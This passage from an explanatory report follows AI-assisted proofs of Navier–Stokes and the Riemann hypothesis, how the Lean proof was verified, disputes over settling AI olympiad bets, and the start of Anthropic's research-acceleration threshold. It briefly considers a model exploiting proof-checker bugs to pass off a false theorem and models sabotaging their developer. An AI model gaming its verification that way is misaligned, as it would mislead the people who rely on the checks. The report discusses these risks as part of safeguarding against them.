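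M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich whose reply appeared beside Nguyen's, thought the medallists had overlooked the best target for their criticism. For decades, he wrote, universities and journals have rewarded mathematicians for the number of results they publish, so it would be strange to blame machines for becoming good at producing them.

### The unforced result of November

On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a 79-page paper on the version of the problem that most experts had wanted solved. They announced a blowup with no outside force, both in infinite space and in a box whose opposite sides join up. This would disprove A and B. It would also prove C and D again, because those versions allow a force but don't require one. Alpöge announced a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis the same day.

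Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* that the pair published a Lean proof of about 600,000 lines. The proof assumes that a particular numerical profile exists, but they did not release the file containing that profile, which they call the certificate. Lean has therefore checked that if a profile with the required properties exists, the equations blow up. Showing that it exists depends on a separate computation with interval arithmetic, in which the computer stores each number as a range that is certain to contain the true value. They had not released that check either.

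They did publish a cryptographic hash of the certificate, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Once the file appears, anyone can use the hash to confirm that it is the one they had on 20 November. The hash protects their claim to priority without releasing the file, but it is no evidence that the profile has the properties the proof needs. In the paper, they promised the certificate "soon". It was still missing on 21 November, and no release has been reported since. Unlike OpenAI's proof of the forced versions, the unforced result can't yet count as fully machine-checked.

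The September dispute affected how the pair released this work. "After last time, we couldn't risk waiting," Buckmaster wrote, apologetically describing the paper as unpolished and written with a lot of help from AI. In September he had regretted publishing, under outside pressure, a text he called "AI slop." Two months later he again released work quickly because he no longer trusted that he would have time to improve it. Faisal cites reports that the pair still used OpenAI's Codex for both the text and the formal code.

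They also posted a human-readable proof, written with Matei Coiculescu, that solutions of the Euler equations can blow up without an external force. OpenAI's agents had already found such a blowup in September.

### The Clay Institute's position

The Clay Mathematics Institute has not accepted or rejected OpenAI's proof. Its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026), published three days after OpenAI's announcement, said the problem had "apparently been settled" and called the institute's own process "deliberately unhurried". Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published on 4 December, still referred to "claims" that someone had settled the problem. The institute acknowledged that its rules date from a time when formal proof-checking was much less developed, but stood by their principles, which concern "both correctness and the broad acceptance that flows from understanding".

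Lean can check that a proof is correct, but the prize also requires mathematicians to accept it. According to Naru News' *What are the Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), a solution must appear in a refereed journal or similar publication, and at least two years must then pass, during which mathematicians around the world come to accept it. Even if a journal had published OpenAI's proof on the day of the announcement, the institute could not award the prize before September 2028. The institute awarded the prize for the Poincaré conjecture, the one Millennium problem already settled, more than seven years after Grigori Perelman's first paper.

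OpenAI says it doesn't intend to claim the prize, but the institute may still have to decide who earned it. Under its rules, the institute must pay special attention to whether a solution "depends crucially" on earlier published insights, and it may include the people who had those insights in the award. Europa Press' *Instituto Clay valorará si la solución al problema de Navier-Stokes depende* (2026) highlighted this rule for Spanish readers. On Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted it too and imagined the million dollars going to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

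## The machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, November 2026

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which many mathematicians considered the most important open problem in their subject. He and Buckmaster posted their unforced Navier–Stokes result the same day. Alpöge had found the Riemann proof with Anthropic's model Claude, and he published it as about 17 million lines of Lean code with no readable paper. The communities that maintain Lean and Mathlib declared it correct the next day, although nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the whole argument.

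### The hypothesis

The hypothesis concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. As a rule of thumb, a whole number x has a 1/ln x chance of being prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Adding up these chances for the numbers below a million gives an estimate of about 78,627 primes, and the actual count is 78,498. The Riemann hypothesis implies that the error in this estimate grows only roughly like the square root of the number you count up to.

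Bernhard Riemann stated it in 1859 in terms of the zeta function,

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

This sum only works for some values of s, but there is a standard way to extend the function to every complex number except 1. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann's hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part 1/2, which puts them on a single line. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) notes that AI had already proved a weaker version, in which the zeros lie at most 3/8 from that line.

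### What Alpöge released

The release consisted of a four-page note and a Lean archive. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, reports that volunteers counted 175,187 files and around 819,000 theorems and lemmas in the archive, and found no explanatory comments. Alpöge had also drafted a version in ordinary language with Claude, but it ran past 250,000 pages and he chose not to publish it. He wrote openly that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

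The note describes the mathematics only in fragments. Alpöge traces the argument to Stepanov's method, which proves a version of the hypothesis for curves over finite number systems. The method limits how many points such a curve can have. In its simplest form, you construct a polynomial of degree d that is zero at each of N points, and arrange for each zero to count m times. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counted this way, so

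N × m ≤ d, and therefore N ≤ d/m

For a given d, a larger m gives a tighter limit. Ordinary whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a zero that counts m times. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating such a zero with a long chain of theta lifts, which carry certain highly symmetric functions from one group of symmetries to another.

Claude's share of the work is harder to establish. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes Alpöge as writing that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, stresses that an exceptionally talented mathematician guided the process over months, and concludes that current AI could not have done it alone. The timeline in Alpöge's note covers only about six weeks, from 6 October to 16 November. Marcus is right that this was a collaboration,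 but nobody has tested what Claude would have done with less expert guidance, so his conclusion about AI working alone is a guess.

### Buzzard's four questions

Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London published *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) on his blog, Xena. The post set out four questions that people should answer before they rely on an AI-generated Lean proof to call a theorem correct. Buzzard was responding to a large batch of results that OpenAI had published in October, but his questions also applied to the Riemann proof.

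Much of the checking is on record because Andrew Sutherland of MIT kept a timed log of it. The times in the table are in UTC and come from Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

| Question | Who answered it, and how | When |
|---|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match the real one? | Experts in Lean and number theory read Mathlib's definition | Before the proof existed |
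| Does the code compile? | Sutherland, then dozens of others, built the whole archive | 16:43 on 20 November |
| Does it prove that statement? | Sutherland and Lean volunteers ran two programs that compare statements | By 22:05 on 20 November |
| Does it exploit a fault in the checker? | They gave the proof to several independently written checkers | First acceptance at 19:05 on 20 November |

At 13:55 on 21 November, about 21 hours after Sutherland's build finished, the Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) announced in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* that they had "full confidence" in the proof and that it satisfied all four of Buzzard's criteria. The Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, which support Lean and Mathlib, endorsed the statement.

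### Why people have to read the statement

A computer can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what mathematicians intended. Buzzard gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. His two-line Lean version looks right and compiles. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the formal statement is false.

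That slip would do little harm, because nobody could prove the false statement. A slip that makes the statement too easy to prove is more dangerous for someone claiming a proof. If a formal version of the Riemann hypothesis covered only some of the zeros, Lean would accept a proof of that weaker statement.

For a claimed disproof, the danger is reversed, since a false formal statement can be disproved even if the original conjecture is true. In August 2026 J. L. Nielsen objected on these grounds to OpenAI's disproof of the Connes rigidity conjecture, arguing that the formal objects were not the intended ones. Roughly, the conjecture is that certain infinite groups can be recovered completely from their von Neumann algebras, which are systems of operators built from the groups. A disproof needs two different groups of the right kind that produce the same algebra. If a Lean definition let in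 groups that don't qualify, or treated different algebras as the same, the program could accept a counterexample that doesn't disprove Connes's conjecture.

Running Lean again can't show whether Nielsen was right. Specialists who know the standard definitions have to compare them with the formal ones, and Nielsen's objection doesn't overturn the disproof unless that comparison supports it.

The Riemann hypothesis was an unusually easy case. Mathlib's version is one line long. For every complex number s, if

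- ζ(s) = 0,
- s is not −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, and
- s is not 1,

then the real part of s is 1/2. The second condition excludes the known zeros at −2, −4 and so on. The third is there because Lean needs every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns the zeta function a value at 1, where it is really infinite.

The definitions behind that line also predate the proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that produced the formal statement. Loeffler and Stoll also formalised a proof of Dirichlet's theorem on primes, a classical result about closely related functions, which gave mathematicians some assurance that the formalised theory worked as intended. Neither Alpöge nor Claude wrote the statement they had to prove, so they had no chance to make it easier.

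Volunteers found a further check. According to Maier, they combined the new proof with earlier Lean code to derive Robin's inequality, which is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis:

σ(n) < e^γ · n · ln ln n, for every whole number n above 5,040

Here σ(n) is the sum of the numbers that divide n, and γ is a constant, about 0.577. This statement doesn't involve complex numbers or the zeta function, so someone who distrusts Mathlib's definition of the zeta function can read it instead.

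Other famous theorems are much harder to read in Lean. Buzzard reports that a proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code that are not in Mathlib. The startup Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on around 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He thinks the best evidence that they are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem, since a wrong definition would probably have made it false.

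Headlines about the "generalised" Riemann hypothesis also need careful reading. Alpöge's archive includes four more theorems, which extend the result to a family of functions called Dirichlet L-functions. Mathematicians often use "generalised Riemann hypothesis" to refer to much broader families, which the Lean code doesn't cover.

### Compiling, comparing and rechecking

Compiling 17 million lines takes a powerful computer. Anthropic had earlier asked Buzzard to look at a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and his own machine ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could make no claims about the work until he had seen it compile, and the company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500GB of memory.

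Sutherland checked the Riemann proof with Claude Code, Anthropic's own programming tool, so it helped that dozens of other people compiled the code too and got an identical copy of the raw proof. Volunteers also repeated the build in a sandbox, where the code could not reach the network or interfere with the rest of the machine.

Buzzard's third question concerns a trick that compilation doesn't detect. A large archive could contain a redefined term, so that a theorem called "Riemann hypothesis" is really about something else. To rule this out, volunteers wrote a short file that stated the five claimed theorems using only Mathlib's definitions and left the proofs blank. Two programs, comparator and con-leche, then confirmed that Alpöge's archive proved exactly those statements. Sutherland also confirmed that the proofs depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, so nobody had simply added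 the hypothesis as an axiom.

The last question had become more urgent since the summer, when people found several bugs in proof checkers. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that AI models had become very good at finding such bugs, and some people worried that a model might exploit one instead of proving a theorem. Breitner had never seen a model try this unless somebody asked it to, but he had still written con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem, provided that standard set theory is sound.

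Con-leche accepted the Riemann proof in just over three minutes. Nanoda, which is written in a different programming language, accepted it in about 28 minutes. A third checker, lean4lean, went through the archive file by file and accepted all of it. No checker found an error, though an older version of con-leche could not read the file because it didn't support one type of object in it.

The communities' official announcement was slightly premature in listing Lean's own kernel among the checkers that had accepted the exported proof. Maier reports that the kernel was still checking the full export on the morning of 22 November, though by then it had accepted all 175,187 files individually. Several other checkers had already accepted the proof, so the discrepancy gave little reason to doubt the result.

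Alpöge announced the proof the day after Anthropic's stock-market debut, so it mattered that nobody had to trust the company to accept the result. He consulted Anthropic's leadership about the timing and called the cynical interpretation of it false. Sutherland published the exported proof, which anyone with a computer with about 50GB of memory can check in minutes. AlphaChip's critics have waited years for Google to provide anything comparable.

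### OpenAI's October release

OpenAI had received a much cooler response six weeks earlier, when it said an unreleased model had produced 372 results that solved open problems or made substantial progress on them. Quanta Magazine later put the number at 377. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that a single agent produced almost all of them from a single prompt. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. If each result answers one problem, the model succeeded on roughly 9%. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the number of problems, which it had left out when it announced the unit distance proof in May.

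Mathematicians objected mainly to the form of the release. *This is normal bad work* (Sophie Huiberts, 2026) argues that anyone who proves a theorem has a duty to explain which steps are new and which are already known. In Huiberts's view, OpenAI neglected this duty, failed to credit ideas properly and spread its results thinly over hundreds of files. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that even the mathematicians advising OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion".

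Formal proofs covered only part of the work. OpenAI supplied Lean code for 290 theorems, but Buzzard estimates that in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper, for example, claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is instead an impressive corollary from the same paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered every main theorem. By mid-November, a sign error had led it to retract three papers that came without Lean code.

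McBurnett downloaded all the formal proofs and confirmed that they were internally consistent, without claiming to understand any of them. One person with a computer could do that for the whole collection, but comparing 290 formal statements with 290 papers takes specialists in many fields. By 12 November, many of the results had not been compared in this way. Buzzard pointed this out, though he had no reason to expect failures.

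The Riemann proof had several advantages. It was one theorem instead of hundreds, so volunteers could concentrate on it, and Mathlib already contained a statement of it. It also had no written proof that could disagree with the Lean version, a problem Hansen had found in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper. And Tao (2026) pointed out in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that people could at least ask a human author for help.

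When a company tries 4,000 problems, readers may wonder whether the ones it solved happened to suit the model. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about dangerous AI for decades, argued that this suspicion no longer applied, because people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign more often than any other problem (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). He is right that nobody chose this target after the fact, but one success with expert help doesn't show how often the method fails.

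By Huiberts's standard, Alpöge had not done his duty to the literature either. He had explained his argument less fully than OpenAI had explained most of its results. But he admitted this, and said he planned to write it up properly and give talks.

### Accepting a proof that nobody understands

Thousands of published results assume the Riemann hypothesis. For mathematicians who accept the proof, the results that need only the versions Alpöge proved no longer depend on an unproved assumption.

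For some, this reliability is the point of mathematics. In October, Thomas Hales (2026) wrote in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that what matters to him is the consistency of mathematics and its "unparalleled reliability in support of science and civilization". His view gained support on the day Alpöge released a proof that was correct although nobody could read it. That same day, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalised hypothesis, a year earlier than planned. Alessandro Masullo had written it without AI, and an expert had been reading it for months. Within about eight hours, readers using AI models had reported problems in it, as Torres (2026) recounts in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. Masullo's proof was faulty even though people could read it.

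But mathematicians also want to learn from a proof why something is true, and so far they have learned very little of that from this one. "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true," Buzzard said. The 250,000 pages surprised Thomas Bloom more than the claim did.

Tao calls the missing work digestion. On 20 November he ranked that day's three results by how far each had been digested. He put the Euler proof first because people could read it. The Navier–Stokes proof came second, with a clear strategy but a rough paper, and the Riemann proof came last. In a lecture that summer, he had argued that mathematicians should care less about who proves a theorem first and more about explaining, refereeing and improving proofs, until a result is "given its right proof rather than its first proof".

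Tao also thinks an AI proof could do harm. On 3 September, days before OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, he warned that a mostly AI-generated solution could spoil that problem as a source of further advances. Famous problems are valuable partly because people invent new methods while trying to solve them, and a bare answer may remove the incentive to invent those methods without supplying them. Whether this happens with the Riemann hypothesis depends on whether people can get ideas out of the code. Number theorists had already begun discussing what the proof's new ideas might make possible.

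Aaronson distinguishes between accepting that the proof is correct and being satisfied with it. On the day of the release, before the official endorsement, he bet that the proof would stand. He conceded that a sufficiently motivated AI could probably exploit Lean's weaknesses to "prove" something false, but saw no sign of it here. He noted that several AI results without Lean proofs had needed retracting, but no results with Lean proofs had. He thought mathematicians would be satisfied only when they could explain and reconstruct the ideas for themselves, which he expected to take years.

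Buzzard and six other leading figures in formal mathematics worry about what will happen if nobody does this work. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard et al., 2026), they welcome AI's new ability to prove theorems but oppose calls to formalise everything as fast as possible. They write that formalising mathematics poorly would probably do lasting damage.

### The Clay Institute's rule

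The Riemann hypothesis is also a Millennium Prize Problem, but formal verification alone does not meet the rules for the $1 million prize, as AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026) reports. In its statement of 4 December, the Clay Mathematics Institute called the hypothesis the "most classical and compelling" of its problems. According to Techkoll's *Clay-institutet kallar Riemannbeviset historiskt men kräver mänsklig förståelse* (2026), the institute described the announcement as a moment of enormous historic significance but said that people must also come to understand the proof rigorously.

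The prize requires refereed publication, a two-year wait and broad acceptance, as it does for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. Alpöge has not yet published a paper that a journal could referee, so the wait has not begun, and the institute can't award the prize before December 2028.

The requirement of acceptance is harder to apply. The institute expects mathematicians to accept a proof because they understand it, as they did after specialists spent years working through Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture. The Lean and Mathlib communities became fully confident in the Riemann proof in a day, with almost no understanding of the argument. Their confidence would be a good start toward meeting the requirement if acceptance meant only agreeing that the theorem is true. The institute ruled out that reading in its December statement, so the prize now depends on whether Alpöge and others can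 turn 17 million lines of code into an argument that people can follow.

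## How forecasts and bets about the Mathematical Olympiad were settled

People had been betting on an AI gold medal at the olympiad for years before OpenAI and Google announced their scores of 35 points in July 2025. The scores won Eliezer Yudkowsky a bet against Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. But the betting sites Polymarket and Kalshi had tied their markets to two prizes with stricter rules, which neither model met. Polymarket shares that would pay a dollar if AI won gold last traded at a tenth of a cent.

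### The rules

The IMO Grand Challenge, an open invitation to build an AI that could win gold, has the strictest rules. The AI must read the problems and write its proofs in Lean, and Lean's kernel must be able to check each proof within ten minutes. Like the students, the AI gets 4.5 hours for each set of three problems. It can use unlimited computing power but not the internet, and it gets no partial credit. The AI's makers must release it as open-source software before the olympiad begins. The organisers called these rules "only a preliminary proposal".

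In November 2023, the trading firm XTX Markets launched a richer contest, offering $5 million for the first publicly shared model to reach gold standard in a competition that the prize's organisers approve (*$10mn AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize Launches*). In *AI Math Olympiad Prize*, Renshaw (2023) described the use of ordinary language for problems and solutions as a big difference from the Grand Challenge. An expert panel marks the solutions by olympiad standards, according to AIMO Prize's *About the Prize*.

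Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about the Grand Challenge in November 2021. Yudkowsky gave AI at least a 16% chance of meeting it by 2025, and Christiano settled on 8%. Yudkowsky disliked the open-source rule, which he called a "foolish little real-world obstacle" that could stop people from recognising an existing ability. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano kept the challenge's time limit but required only that the AI exist before the olympiad.

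Also in 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 subject experts and superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting world events. One question asked when AI would win olympiad gold. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold by 2025, while the experts gave it 8.6%.

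Polymarket's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025* attracted 929 traders and about $1 million in trades. The market would resolve to yes, according to the first sentence of its rules, if any AI won gold at the olympiad by the end of the year. The rules then listed the Grand Challenge and the AIMO Prize as the deciding sources. Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?* had a similar headline, but under the contract terms in *IMOAI*, it paid out only if someone had won one of those two prizes.

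| | What counted as gold | Who judged | Ordinary-language proofs | Unlimited computing | Result after July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO Grand Challenge | Enough complete Lean proofs for a human gold, from an open-source AI | Lean's kernel | No | Yes, within the time limit | Neither model qualified |
| AIMO Grand Prize | Gold standard in an approved competition, from a publicly shared model | Expert panel | Yes | No limit in the published principles | Neither model qualified |
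| Yudkowsky and Christiano's bet | Enough complete solutions for gold, from an AI built before the olympiad | Either man, relying on the company's marking if defensible | Yes | Yes, within the time limit | Yes |
| Forecasting Research Institute's question | "Gold-level performance" | The institute | Accepted | Not given in its summary | Yes |
| Polymarket's 2025 market | A win in the Grand Challenge or AIMO Prize | Those two contests | Only through AIMO | Depended on the contest | "Yes" fell to 0.1 cents |

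The AIMO Prize was still running a year later. *Fields Model Day with AIMO Winners and Organisers* (2026), a notice from the Japanese research institute NII, reports that over 4,000 teams took part in 2026 and that the organisers awarded more than $2.5 million. It lists winners of smaller prizes but no winner of the Grand Prize.

### How Christiano judged the bet

Manifold, a website where people bet play money, ran a market on the bet under the title *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The market would resolve yes if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded.

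Early in 2025, one trader argued in the market's comments that a new model should count if it reached gold on the 2024 problems and had never seen them. Another trader, Eric Neyman, replied that the bet required an AI built before the olympiad in question. Christiano agreed with Neyman and said he would judge only by the 2025 olympiad.

The phrase "end of 2025" caused a second disagreement. Yudkowsky had spoken of the "technical capability" existing by then, so a model finished in November and tested on July's problems might have satisfied his version of the bet but not Christiano's. Christiano said he would have given Yudkowsky's version a probability of about 10% instead of 8%. He added that if Yudkowsky claimed victory on those grounds, the two of them hadn't been predicting the same event.

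Just before the contest, when the market stood at 45%, Christiano published much fuller rules. Several covered exactly what OpenAI and Google went on to do:

- A company could mark its own proofs, as long as its conclusion looked defensible.
- The AI could write many candidate proofs but had to choose one to submit. A company could split its computers among a hundred approaches, but it could not make a hundred full attempts, each using all of its computers, and report the best.
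- If a company would not say how long its system ran, and the system seemed to benefit from a lot of computing, Christiano would assume it had broken the time limit.
- If the attempt took place within a week of the olympiad, he would trust that nobody had adjusted the system after seeing the problems, unless there were clear signs that someone had.

Google's wording about its time limit was ambiguous, but Gemini stayed within 4.5 hours a day under either interpretation. Nobody outside the companies could check whether they had followed the rule against repeated attempts, so Christiano had to trust that they had. The market resolved yes with his confirmation, on 9 December according to Manifold's page.

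The stake was credibility, which Christiano measured in bits. One bit doubles the weight that an observer gives one forecaster relative to the other. Yudkowsky had given the event twice the probability that Christiano had, so a yes earned him

log₂(16/8) = 1 bit

If the answer had been no, Christiano would have gained only log₂(92/84), about an eighth of a bit. He later warned against taking the doubling literally, because neither man had thought about the question for long.

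Christiano had also given AI a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem at any olympiad from 2022 to 2025. That forecast held up, since both models failed on problem 6 in 2025. It was closer to his real doubt about whether AI could handle problems that need a new idea. He had expected any gold would probably come from a conventional theorem prover in a year with a low cutoff. Instead, it came from language models in a year when gold required 35 points.

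### Whether anyone had met the Grand Challenge

Google's announcement started an argument among Lean users the same day. Thaman (2025), in *gdm claims gold medal*, admired the result but said it didn't meet the Grand Challenge because the model was proprietary. Another user suggested that the committee could relax the open-source rule and perhaps the Lean requirement, since the olympiad's coordinators had checked the proofs. Thaman answered that "you cannot waive off the pre-agreed upon criteria post-hoc". Kevin Buzzard wrote that the challenge was "absolutely" intended to require proof-checking software and open-source methods.

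The proposal to relax the Lean rule was reasonable, because the IMO Grand Challenge's only stated reason for using Lean is to remove ambiguity about scoring, and the coordinators' marks largely did that. Google's model would still have failed the open-source rule, because outsiders could not run it themselves. Nobody in the thread claimed that Google had met the challenge.

ByteDance Seed (2025) reported that its Seed Prover, which works in Lean, officially scored 30 points, enough for silver, after three days of attempts. Two of those points were partial credit, which the Grand Challenge doesn't allow, so under its rules the score would have been 28 even if its time limit were ignored. ByteDance's team completed proofs of the first five problems after the competition.

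### Misjudging progress and misjudging the rules

A forecast can go wrong because AI improves faster or slower than expected, or because the forecaster misunderstands what will count. For a question that can only resolve yes if AI reaches gold, the chance of a yes is

P(AI reaches gold) × P(the result meets the rules, if AI reaches gold)

Prices before the contest suggest that the second factor mattered a lot. Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad (IMO) 2025?* accepted proofs in formal or ordinary language and did not require the AI to be open source. One trader noticed that its price was about 70%, while real-money markets stood at 30%. Another guessed that the real-money markets required open-source AI. If both groups of traders thought AI had a 70% chance of reaching gold, the real-money traders must have given a gold-level result about a 43% chance of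 meeting the rules (0.7 × 0.43 ≈ 0.3). This estimate is rough because the two groups were different people, and some may have been more sceptical about AI.

After July, traders who had bet "no" because they thought AI was bad at proofs held winning positions, and so did traders who had bet "no" because they thought Google would never publish its model. Only the second group had foreseen what would happen. The final price doesn't show how many traders were in each group.

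Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, complains that prediction markets are "constantly trying to screw you over by gaming resolution criteria". That seems too harsh here, because both sites published their rules. Their headlines were misleading, though, and Polymarket repeated the problem in *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026?*, which opened in November 2025 and names the same two contests. In August 2026, after several models had scored 42 out of 42, that market's price implied a chance of 15% to 22%.

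The superforecasters' 2.3% forecast was too low mainly because they underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute scored them on three other AI questions from the same tournament, about scores on standard benchmarks, where there was much less room to dispute what counted. The superforecasters gave the outcomes that occurred probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%. The experts did better, at 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%, but also underestimated progress.

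Christiano also overestimated how hard it is to win gold, which he called a classic mistake for people judging tasks in their own field. He at first thought an AI gold was well over five years away, then raised his estimate of the chances within a week after looking up real olympiad problems and medal cutoffs. He also said that AI had since progressed in mathematics faster than he expected, near the 90th percentile of his expectations.

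### Todd's scoring of forecasts

The olympiad was one of many cases in which forecasters underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. By his account, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Advances that the leaders expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

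Todd also scored his own forecasts. In August 2025 he joined a forecasting panel and predicted that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath, the benchmark OpenAI had paid for, by the end of 2026. Models had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He had not expected 97% until 2030. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, he forecast 23% by the end of 2026, and AI passed 50% a year early.

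Epoch AI's June 2026 corrections to FrontierMath raised models' scores, so the comparison needs adjusting. But even if a model had failed all the flawed problems, which made up 42% of the original, a score of 94% on the new version would correspond to roughly half on the old one, and Todd's 32% would still have been far too low.

He gives two reasons for his misses. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether a recent speed-up would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also expected benchmark scores to rise by a fixed number of points, when low scores tend to multiply. A model that has gone from 2% to 4% may later go from 10% to 20% in the time he would have expected it to reach 12%.

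Forecasts were furthest off on new mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054. OpenAI's model solved Navier–Stokes less than two years after the survey. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by December 2027. If the question had been whether AI would win a Millennium Prize by then, the answer would be no despite the solution, because the Clay Institute waits two years before awarding the prize.

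Todd notes that most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on employment or economic output by now, and they were right. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament were too optimistic about green hydrogen and machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, so their low estimates for AI don't come from a general habit of underestimating technology.

### Whether lenient rules distort the record

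The Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy, offers an easy way to test whether forecasters look bad only because judges were lenient in accepting closed models and companies' own marking. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where yes is 1 and no is 0, so a lower score is better. The table scores each recorded probability under both possible outcomes. It treats all four as answers to one question, although their exact terms differed.

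| Forecaster | Probability of gold | Score if yes | Score if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 0.71 | 0.026 |
| Subject experts | 8.6% | 0.84 | 0.007 |
| Christiano | 8% | 0.85 | 0.006 |
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.95 | 0.001 |

The ranking of the forecasters reverses depending on the rules used. Yudkowsky comes first under lenient rules and the superforecasters come first under the Grand Challenge's rules, even though what each of them knew about AI is the same in both cases. Lenient rules favor whoever gave the higher probability and strict rules favor whoever gave the lower one, so neither kind makes forecasters in general look more accurate.

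Here the lenient outcome is the better guide to who understood AI progress, because the models' proofs were good enough for gold whether or not Google published its code. The underestimates on benchmark scores support the same conclusion. Vagueness also had little effect on this bet. If Christiano had committed to 10% for the looser "end of 2025" version, his score would have been 0.81 instead of 0.85.

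### What to fix before the event

A question writer first has to decide whether the question is about what AI can do, who can use it or whether someone has won a prize, and then say so in the headline. The olympiad disputes also point to some narrower choices:

- The judge. The Grand Challenge had only draft rules, and one participant in Thaman's thread called it "sort of dead" by 2025, which made it a poor choice to settle a million-dollar market. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* records a simpler arrangement. The two bettors dropped the open-source condition and agreed in advance that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz would decide any dispute.
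- The system. *An AI model published prior to the 2025 IMO achieves gold medal performance*, another Manifold market, ran into trouble when researchers reported gold-level proofs from a public model that they had given hints and a new scaffold. Traders disagreed about whether it was still the model published before the contest. One of those who thought it wasn't admitted to having money on the outcome.
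- The attempts. The rules should say how many answers the AI may submit and whether people can help to choose between them.
- Missing information. Companies rarely publish every test condition, so the rules need a default for what they leave out, like Christiano's for running times.
- The deadline. Manifold's second market required a report within a month of the olympiad, to reduce the risk that models would train on the published solutions.

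Strict conditions are useful when people care whether those conditions are met. Someone deciding whether schools need to worry about AI-written homework wants to know what students can use, so an unreleased model doesn't matter much to them yet. But strict conditions mislead readers who take a "no" to mean that the ability doesn't exist. Anyone who relied on Polymarket's price at the end of 2025 would have concluded that AI was far from olympiad gold, five months after two models had reached it.

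Decisions can depend on how a bet is settled. In 2022 Christiano wrote that losing the bet might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. If he had kept the open-source rule, he would have won on a technicality and, under his plan, had no reason to change that estimate.

Asking two questions avoids most of this problem. While the bet was about whether any AI could reach gold, *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal on it?* (2025) asked whether the public could get gold-level solutions from a model available before the contest. It resolved no on 29 July. Anyone who saw both answers would know that an AI could reach gold but the public didn't have access to it yet.

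## Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research, 2025 to 2026

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Over the previous year it had judged that one model after another fell short, while admitting that this was getting harder to establish. When a company says that its model has won a contest, critics usually suspect it of claiming too much. With a capability threshold, they have reason to suspect it of claiming too little, because a developer that admits reaching one takes on extra duties. The developer also writes the threshold and tests its own models against it.

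The threshold matters because AI that makes AI research much faster could bring the other dangers sooner. Models could become able to help build weapons or sabotage their developer before anyone has prepared safeguards.

### The precedent of May 2025

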